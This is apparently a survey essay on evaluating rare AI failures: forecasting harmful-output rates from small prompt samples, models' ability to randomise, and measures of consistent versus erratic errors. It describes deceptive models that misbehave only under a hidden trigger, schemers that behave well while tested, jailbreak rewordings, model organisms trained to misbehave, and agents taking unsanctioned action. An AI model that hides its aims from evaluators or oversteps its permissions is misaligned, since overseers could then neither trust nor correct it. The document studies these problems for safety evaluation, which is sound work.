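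The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Jones and colleagues also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gave an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Most of the true probabilities were very small, so even an error by a large factor was seldom large in absolute terms.

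The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. They therefore tend to overestimate harm, but about one in three would still make a model look safer than it is.

Much of the uncertainty comes from relying on so few prompts. In the worked example, if the top 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. If the probability were 0.0005, the forecast would fall to 0.6%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it more stable, but all ten come from the same small sample.

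In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. This is only a stand-in for harm, because a real answer could convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a sign of useful content. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. These prompts had much higher elicitation probabilities, because 100 answers are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

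Importance sampling could remove this obstacle. Measuring rates of about 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts would take well over 10 million plain samples, but perhaps 500,000 from an altered model. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction with 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests. They estimated the harm rate of each and used 30% of them to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

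1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the test prompts have rates above 10%, for instance, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one that does. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues randomly divided the 25 rewordings of each request between the test set and the "new" prompts, so nearly every new prompt reworded a request already in the test set. The Gumbel curve is meant to predict rates higher than any in the test set, which the formula cannot do.

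The same approach can forecast other kinds of failure. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 where no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a fixed forecasting method can predict their worst failures more accurately.

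### What the forecasts assume

The test prompts have to resemble the ones that the model will receive. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and did not study what happens when they differ. Recent conversations are a reasonable sample of next month's ordinary use, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Differences in wording matter even when no one is attacking the model. For one StrongREJECT request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had a harm rate of 1 in 5,000, but the rate for the worst of 25 rewordings was 45%. A test with a single wording of each request would miss most of that range.

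The tail also has to be smooth, so that the worst prompts in the test are milder versions of the worst prompts in service. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, which motivates the form but does not prove it. An evaluator can check the form by holding out part of her data. With 10,000 prompts, she can fit the curve to a random 1,000 and see whether it predicts the worst of the rest. A bend in the curve within those 10,000 is a warning, although a straight line does not rule out a bend further on.

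Finally, most of these methods need access that outsiders often lack. Importance sampling requires token probabilities from two models, and Pernice and Aranguri's blends require both models' scores. The weighted method does not need internal activations if it groups answers by the judge's score, but it still has to continue partly written answers, which the interface to Claude Fable 5.1, for example, does not allow. An evaluator with only an ordinary interface can still fit a Gumbel curve to rates measured by repeated sampling, as Jones and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

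### A condition that the test never meets

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of data from earlier years would show a rising trend leading up to this failure. The test contains only prompts that don't meet the condition, so a Gumbel curve may fit the results perfectly and still not predict what the model does when the condition is met.

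Suppose the condition holds for one prompt in a million and makes harm certain. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing no such prompts. If the other prompts follow the curve in the table, the forecast harm rate for the worst prompt in a million is 5.4%, but the true rate is 100%. The error can be larger if the condition becomes common later. In 2032 it would hold for every prompt, so the model would fail every time despite a measured failure rate of zero.

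The refund agent that refuses on one particular date is a harmless version of the same problem. If the evaluator tests it on any other day, she will find that every complaint has a tiny chance of refusal. Importance sampling would give a more precise estimate of that chance, and the estimate would be correct for that day. She could discover the rule only by changing the date, and to do that she would first have to suspect that the date matters.

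Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hope to avoid guessing the condition. The center's 2024 article *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case for methods that train a model on the bad inputs people manage to find. It proposes estimating the probability of a failure from the network's internal workings, without running the model on any input that causes the failure. Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than those that use only its answers. So far his team has tested such internal methods on models with one to four layers.

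## Whether language models can randomise on purpose

The refund agent's date rule only looks random, but another agent might randomise its actions on purpose. If language models could not do this, an evaluator could rule out deliberate randomisation as an explanation for a 5% refusal rate.

### Why an agent would choose to be random

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, an opponent who notices will show tails and win every round. If the first player shows heads 70% of the time, an opponent who always shows tails still wins 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.4 pennies per round. In general, an opponent who knows that the first player shows heads with probability p can gain an average of |2p − 1| pennies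 per round, which is zero only when p is 1/2.

Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to several actions a mixed strategy. Choosing heads and tails with equal probability is the only strategy in this game that no opponent can exploit. The individual choices also have to be unpredictable, since a player who strictly alternates heads and tails plays each half the time but loses every round once an opponent spots the pattern.

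In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least, and equal probabilities limit that attacker's success rate to 75%. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and hardly ever inspected A or D, so an attacker could have succeeded 99.9% of the time.

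### Three abilities and two sources of randomness

To randomise well, a model has to recognise that the situation calls for it, work out the right probabilities, and produce choices that follow them. In the server test, the prompt specified the need to randomise and the probabilities, so the failure was in producing the choices.

A model that answers immediately with one of four letters can randomise by giving each letter a probability of 25% and letting the sampler draw one. A model that reasons first has usually settled on a letter by the time it answers, so sampling that letter adds little randomness. Its choices can then vary only if its reasoning varies. The reasoning may vary by accident, through chance token draws, or because the model deliberately constructs a random choice, for example by writing a string of characters and calculating an answer from it.

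A constructed choice still needs an unpredictable starting point, because under greedy decoding the model would write the same string every time, apart from numerical noise. But unlike a direct draw by the sampler, the calculation leaves a trace in the reasoning that an evaluator may be able to read.

### Recognising when to randomise

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models recognise when to randomise, separately from whether they can do it, by supplying the random choices. The models played a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races one unused horse per round, and the faster horse wins a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In every round the program offered each model a randomly drawn horse,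 which the model could race or ignore.

Yang measured how strongly the choices favoured deliberate randomising over a plan that ignored the offer. In the analysis, when seven horses are left, a randomising model has a 66% chance of racing the offered horse, compared with 14% for a model following its own plan. Racing the offered horse in that round therefore favours randomising by 4.6 to 1. Doing so in all seven rounds favours it by about 600 to 1, although the last round adds no evidence because only one horse is left.

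Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent under each of three prompts. GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro showed little sign of randomising under any prompt. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the offered horse more often when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium, particularly against one another. Against the two weaker models, they often tried to exploit their opponent's predictability instead.

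Exploiting a predictable opponent earns more than playing at random, so that last result is not a failure. The hint's effect is weak evidence of recognition, because the prompt contained the answer, but it does show that some models act on advice to randomise when someone else supplies the randomness.

### Knowing the right probabilities

*Do Language Models Mix?* uses a version of matching pennies in which the right mix is harder to guess than in the ordinary game. In each cell of the table, the first number is the prize for the player who chooses the row, and the second is the opponent's.

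| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses top with probability p. On average, the opponent earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from right. If these differ, the opponent can earn more by choosing the better one, so the row player should make them equal, which gives p = 1/2. This does not depend on the row player's own large prize, k, which affects only the opponent's probability of choosing left, 1/k.

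Six models played this game, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With k at 8 and reasoning switched on, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Similarly, 96% of the human subjects in an earlier experiment chose top.

The models often worked out the right mix of actions but then argued for a single one. In a sample of replies from the games with larger prizes, all 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku did this. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action is defensible in a single game, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, but it becomes a weakness when thousands of copies of the model all pick the same one.

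With k at 2, the models chose top close to 50% of the time on average, which is the correct rate. But half of the prompts listed top first and half listed it second, and Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Its average therefore looked like a perfect mix, even though its answer to each prompt was fixed.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The simplest way to test whether a model can choose randomly is to ask it for a random number. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, did this 75,600 times, using six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. The usual answer was 3 for numbers between 1 and 5, and 7 for numbers between 1 and 10. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 each gave that 7 about 80% of the time. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied in some models and languages, but the same numbers remained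 the most common.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows how a constructed choice can fail. In one reply, the model proposed using the current time, assumed it was 3:14:23, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3. The method was reasonable, but the model had no clock and had made up the time.

The prompt asked only for "a random number", so a favourite number does not strictly break the instruction. People favour 7 as well. Later experiments removed this ambiguity by stating the probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45% probability and "0" otherwise, and it answered "1" in 2 of 100 requests. All eight models they tested switched from nearly always "0" to nearly always "1" as the stated probability passed 50%.

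Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared how well models sample from a distribution with how well they describe it. When asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. They measured errors by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target probabilities. Always choosing A gives (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.03 for descriptions and between 0.43 and 0.52 for samples, depending on the prompt.

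This comparison favours the descriptions, since the prompt contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A second experiment is more convincing because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its direct estimates differed from the real results by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people, one at a time.

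The gap seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked models for a digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models chose numbers less uniformly than their base models in all 15 usable pairs. In the OLMo-2 family, the average distance from the target rose at each training stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer. That cannot be the whole cause, because Jang and colleagues found the same change in a Mistral model whose published training did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback.

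Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. On some tasks, the scores of GPT-4o's top two tokens differed by 14 points. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 448 tasks, such as giving one possible number of faulty parts in a batch or shuffling a short list. Each model answered every task 100 times at temperature 1 with reasoning off, and a statistical test compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. The statistical test is lenient, because with 100 numerical answers a model fails only if the share of its answers below some value differs from the correct share by more than about 22 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed when the statistical test used the first 2, 20 or 100 answers.

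| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.0 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 4.7 |

An ordinary random number generator passes every task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the newest models tested, did worse than the small Qwen3.5-2B and failed every shuffling task. Abaskohi and colleagues tried turning reasoning on in four models, which raised the pass rate by at most 3.5 points.

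### What narrows the gap

Showing a model its own earlier choices corrects the frequencies but leaves the choices predictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, six models were told to mix two actions evenly over ten choices in a row. Five of them came within about 5 points of 50%, but only by switching action 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of 48. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that some models' samples matched a target more closely than a true random sampler's did. Such a close match can be a sign that a model is balancing its choices to meet the target instead of drawing each one independently.

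Giving the model a random number works much better. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose one of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result, 4.47, down to 4, and chose the colour in position 4, counting from zero. With a fresh number for each request, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed tests for both equal probabilities and a bell curve.

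A tool that generates random numbers helps only if its seed changes. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the results kept repeating, probably because the software started every session from the same seed. An evaluator who fixes every seed in the test environment can accidentally cause the same problem, so both the tool's seed and the sampler's should vary between runs.

Models can also randomise without outside help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and use it to choose an answer. To answer heads 30% of the time, a model might write "K7m", add the character codes 75, 55 and 109 to get 239, and divide by 10. A remainder of 0 to 2 would mean heads, and any other remainder would mean tails. Here the remainder is 9, so the answer is tails.

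Adding several characters reduces the effect of favourite ones. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely options by whether the sum is even, and each character independently has a 70% chance of an even code. The sum of n characters is even with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.4^n

which is 70% for one character and 50.5% for five.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on the 30/70 coin. On the error measure they used, always answering tails scores 117 and a true random generator averages 1.9. GPT-4o's error fell from 117 to 9.6 and DeepSeek-R1's from 70 to 1.5. At rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, but when it was simply told to choose at random, it still played in patterns that the programs could exploit.

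The method fails if the model keeps writing the same string. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". They also found that all six models they checked favoured certain characters, but the formula above suggests that this matters less than repetition. Their own method has the model write two strings and record which has the higher character code at each position. If the model favours the same characters to the same degree in both strings, each string is equally likely to have the higher code, apart from ties. Their method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 comparisons.

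Training may also help models randomise on purpose. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on artificial distributions improved their sampling, including from distributions they had not seen in training.

### Having the ability and using it

*Do Language Models Mix?* also gave its six models a random number tool, both in the game and in a separate task that stated the probabilities. The first two columns of figures show the average error in the stated-probability task, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the models used the tool in games where k was 4 or 8 (for Gemini 3.8 Flash, only when it was 8).

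| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Game decisions using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly all |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

With the tool, all six models followed stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows. Gemma 4 had the smallest error, yet it rarely used the tool in the game once the prize for top was large. Demonstrating that the refund agent can refuse 5% of claims when told to would therefore not show that it was doing so in the 400 test runs.

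Without the tool, when the instructions named unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash always took the likelier action, and GPT-6 Luna took the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. If the refund agent resembles these models and has no source of random numbers, a plan to refuse one claim in twenty would probably produce almost no refusals. Twenty refusals in 400 runs, with no tool call and no calculation in the reasoning, would therefore fit unlucky draws or a spread policy better than a deliberate 5% refusal rate.

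This argument makes deliberate randomisation less likely but does not rule it out. Some companies show only summaries of a model's reasoning, and a summary could leave out a calculation. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) finds that frontier models can keep to very low rates of action under some conditions.

The evaluator therefore has to test whether the agent in question randomises deliberately. She can first count refusals separately for each wording and each order of the options, since fixed responses to these details can look random when the results are pooled. If the agent's answers still vary within a single prompt, she can check whether it had a source of randomness and used it. Even if it did, finding out why requires experiments that change the agent's reasons to be unpredictable.

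## Measuring whether a model's failures are consistent or erratic

An agent that refuses 5% of valid complaints may fail consistently, refusing the same 5 out of 100 in every run, or erratically, with a 5% chance of refusing any complaint in each run. An evaluator can check which it is before asking why the agent refuses, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference.

### Bias and variance

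Statisticians split the error of a predictor into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average. They usually estimate the two by training the predictor many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and sample many answers to each question. They define

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

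Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, and each run scores 1 or 0. The average squared error is 1 − p. The average score, p, is 1 − p short of a perfect score, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), the same quantity as the prediction variance of a test score. Dividing it by the error gives

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. In this pass-or-fail case, the result is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would not recur if the agent ran the task again. It is 0 for the agent that always refuses the same five complaints and 0.95 for the agent that refuses any complaint 5% of the time.

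### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), SWE-bench Verified and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled each three times, so the variance on those tests includes the effect of changing the prompt.

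For every model and task, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so a second comparison split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. On SWE-bench, the same was true of runs with more actions.

This does not show that extra reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it. A model may also reason for longer because it is undecided. Long reasoning looks more like a sign of erratic failure than a cause of it, because when Hägele and colleagues changed the length directly, by giving the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy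 rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew.

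*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue their goals. Entities that the first group judged more intelligent tended to seem less consistent to the second. The survey had only 11 raters, and it is evidence about their opinions more than about the entities' behaviour.

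Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that advanced AI systems' failures on long tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flawed training objectives, which would produce consistent errors no matter how capable the model became.

Bias is weak evidence that a model has the wrong goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias on that question, but probably because it doesn't know the answer. RobertM (2026), a forum writer, makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* to the imitation experiment, in which the smaller models were biased because they lacked ability. A fall in bias of this kind is little evidence about what a capable model would pursue.

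### How better accuracy can raise the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, about the multiple-choice tests used in the comparison of model sizes. In these tests, the error of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

In these tests each answer is a single letter. The code gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter about 10^−12, so a correct answer has an error near 0 and a wrong one an error of about 27.6. The centre of a set of answers is their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose eight of nine answers are A and one is B. The average logarithm is −27.6 × 1/9, or −3.1, for A and −27.6 × 8/9, or −24.6, for B. Converted back, A is about two billion times as probable as B, so the centre is almost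 exactly A. If A is correct, there is practically no bias and the whole error counts as variance. In general,

error-incoherence ≈ share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

Graham and colleagues ran the original code on four invented sets of nine answers. The last column is calculated from the squared-error formula, which Hägele and colleagues also used as a check.

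| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Differ from the most common | Wrong | Error-incoherence | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model that answers at random. The squared-error version is less extreme but also rates the most accurate model as the most incoherent.

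The first row is defensible if the measure describes only the errors that remain. The model's single mistake differs from its usual answer, and a rerun would probably correct it. Comparisons between models are harder to defend. Suppose two models answer ten hard questions ten times each. The smaller one always gives the same wrong answer to six questions and gets each of the others right seven times. It makes 72 errors, and 12 of its answers differ from its most common ones, so its score is 12/72, or 0.17. The larger one is always wrong in the same way on two questions and gets each of the others right nine times. It makes 28 errors, and 8 of its answers differ from its most common ones, so its score is 8/28, or 0.29. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its score is higher because it gives consistently wrong answers to fewer questions.

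Graham and colleagues therefore measured the same data in four other ways:

- the entropy of the answers, a measure of spread explained below;
- how often two answers to the same question disagree;
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one;
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right.

In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest on the hardest fifth of MMLU. The same was true on GPQA. This undermines the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions, at least in the ordinary sense of "erratic".

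The finding about longer reasoning holds up better. Graham and colleagues did not re-measure it. Accuracy falls on the questions that take longest, which would tend to lower error-incoherence instead of raising it. In the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the models also gave a probability for every option, so these results depend less on the quirk of single-letter answers.

Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, had replied to RobertM's criticisms before Graham and colleagues published theirs. He defended the measure as a description of the kind of errors a model makes, separate from their number, and apologised for "sloppy" parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. In another comment, the team agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample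 error-consistency" as a more precise one. These replies make the claim narrower and clearer, but they do not address the four measures that fall with size.

### Ambiguity and indifference

A second objection applies to any measure based on how much answers vary. According to Graham and colleagues, a perfectly consistent model may give conflicting answers for two reasons. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently on different runs, as in the shutdown tests discussed in the next section. Or the model may have no preference between the options but have to name one.

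Their example of indifference is an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. The models favoured some countries with a certain probability, which made the models' values look unstable. When other researchers added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time. Either cause might also explain why Sonnet 4, in an example from *The Hot Mess of AI*, switched between two permitted answers about being disconnected in almost every sample.

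For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude both causes. Each question has one natural reading and either high stakes or a clear right answer. In one question, a user who has had four beers and feels fine asks whether it is all right to drive home. Other questions are about what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control, or which tools it has. The model can answer in its own words. Refusing every time counts as a single position, as does always replying that it has no preference.

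### Entropy over positions

Graham and colleagues sample 20 answers to each question and have a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sort them into incompatible positions. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ_k p_k × log p_k

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If 17 answers advise against driving, 2 allow it and 1 allows it only on quiet roads, then

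H = −(0.85 × log 0.85 + 0.10 × log 0.10 + 0.05 × log 0.05)
= 0.138 + 0.230 + 0.150
= 0.52 nats

Raising e to the entropy H gives the effective number of positions, which is 1.7 here. An even split between two positions would give 2, and 20 answers that all contradict one another would give 20.

The closest forerunner is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and later work used to detect made-up answers. It also calculates entropy over groups of answers, but it groups them by meaning. "Take a taxi" and "ask a friend to drive" would fall into separate groups because they mean different things, but they belong to a single position because one adviser could sincerely give both.

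When the judge sorted the same answers again in a different order, it gave the same verdict on whether a set held one position or several in 92% of cases. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the first judge's verdicts equally often. Both judges are Claude models, so they may share some mistakes. Twenty samples are also too few to reliably find rare positions, such as a refusal that occurs 5% of the time.

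The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average spread of 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. One dissenting answer out of 20 gives a spread of 0.20 nats, so the average would be the same if three questions in ten had a single dissenting answer and the rest had none. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced only one position.

Graham and colleagues do not conclude that these models are coherent in general, because they designed the test to count only glaring contradictions and the questions resemble those that companies train their models to answer firmly. The low scores do suggest that some of the variation found in earlier studies came from ambiguity or indifference.

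### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers often train a model to have a known fault so that they can study it, and call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. Many model organisms are narrow fine-tunes, meaning their extra training covers a single kind of example. Graham and colleagues tested several, all built on GPT-4.1. One was trained on code with hidden security flaws, one on answers that cheat on a stated goal, and one, called Wolf, on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography. Others were trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions.

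Their average spread was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than that of the ordinary models. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, or 2.4 effective positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Wolf was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?", which suggests a habit of mentioning Hitler more than a stable belief about itself.

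Damaged ability may explain part of the inconsistency. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94%, the insecure-code model 78% and the cheating model 74%, and the last two were also the most inconsistent. But Wolf also became inconsistent and still scored 95%, so a model can become inconsistent without getting worse at mathematics.

A smaller experiment separates scatter from fixed responses to wording. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They then split the total spread:

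total spread = spread due to the wording + average spread within one wording

If a model says "yes" 20 times to one version of a question and "no" 20 times to each of the other two, the total entropy is 0.64 nats, all due to the wording. If one-third of the answers to every version are "yes", the total is about the same, but it all comes from variation among answers to the same wording. For the fine-tuned models, the entropy within one wording was several times the entropy due to the wording, so they contradicted themselves even when the prompt stayed the same. An evaluator could split the refund agent's entropy the same way, with dates in place of wordings. An agent that always refuses on one date and never on any other would have no entropy within any date.

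Arcadia Alignment (2026) reports similar damage in *Your model organisms might be fried*. Almost every model organism it tested, including some that still did well on MMLU, had less consistent preferences than the model it was built from. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found clear signs of the training subject in such models' internal activity, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of them. Graham and colleagues likewise restored normal consistency in the economics models by adding an equal amount of harmless data, although they ran only a few trials. Adding written reasoning to the training examples of three other models helped, but not enough.

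These results matter most for experiments in which a model organism stands in for an AI that steadily pursues a harmful goal. An organism that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time might have one harmful aim that it usually hides, or it might drift between acting as a villain, a normal assistant and a romance writer. The 20% rate doesn't distinguish these cases. A detection method that catches the drifting model may be responding to its confusion, and could miss a model with a steady aim.

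Other uses are less affected. A study can show that training on insecure code spreads bad behaviour to unrelated subjects even if the resulting model has no stable character, as some commenters on Arcadia Alignment's post point out. But before using a model organism as a stand-in for a schemer (a model that deliberately hides its aims), researchers should at least check that its answers about those aims agree from run to run.

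### Scatter does not show purpose

A model that randomises deliberately would look erratic on all these measures. One commenter on RobertM's post points out that a player using the best mixed strategy in a game would count as highly "incoherent". In matching pennies, a perfect player's choices have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the highest possible with two actions.

If the refund agent refused one claim in twenty so that fraudsters couldn't predict its decisions, its error-incoherence would be 0.95 and the expected shares of its two actions would have an entropy of 0.20 nats. An agent that refused equally often because of chance in token sampling would have the same scores. Graham and colleagues' judge could distinguish the two agents only if the first explained its policy in its answers.

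Consistency is also a poor guide to whether a model is failing on purpose. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a schemer's errors would show up as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome that nobody intended. In an earlier exchange with another commenter, RobertM had suggested that a schemer could look friendly and make erratic errors for as long as anyone was measuring it. This is true of any schemer that behaves well during tests, since the only errors it would make there are ordinary mistakes.

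## Finding out why a behaviour appears in only some runs

Suppose one refund agent refuses 5% of claims on purpose and another refuses 5% by accident. An evaluator who runs each agent 400 times on the same complaint should expect about 20 refusals from each. If the runs are independent, any given number of refusals is as likely from one agent as from the other. So if she initially put the chance that an agent's refusals were deliberate at one in ten, the count gives her no reason to change that estimate, and neither would 20,000 refusals in 400,000 runs. To find out why the agent refuses, she has to change something and see whether the refusal rate changes with it.

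The cybersecurity incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is a real example of this problem. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models. The count showed how common the behaviour was, but the institute needed further experiments to investigate the cause.

### Replaying the refusals

The evaluator can start by replaying the 20 refusals on a deterministic server with their original seeds and the saved database responses, then replay them without any timeouts.

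If the saved inputs and seeds no longer reproduce the refusals, rounding probably caused the text to diverge, and she should replay all 400 seeds. If about 20 runs still end in refusal, but different ones, numerical noise affects which runs end in refusal but has little effect on how many do. Even an exact replay can't tell her whether a refusal was an unlucky draw or a choice that the model favours, because the same seed reproduces either one.

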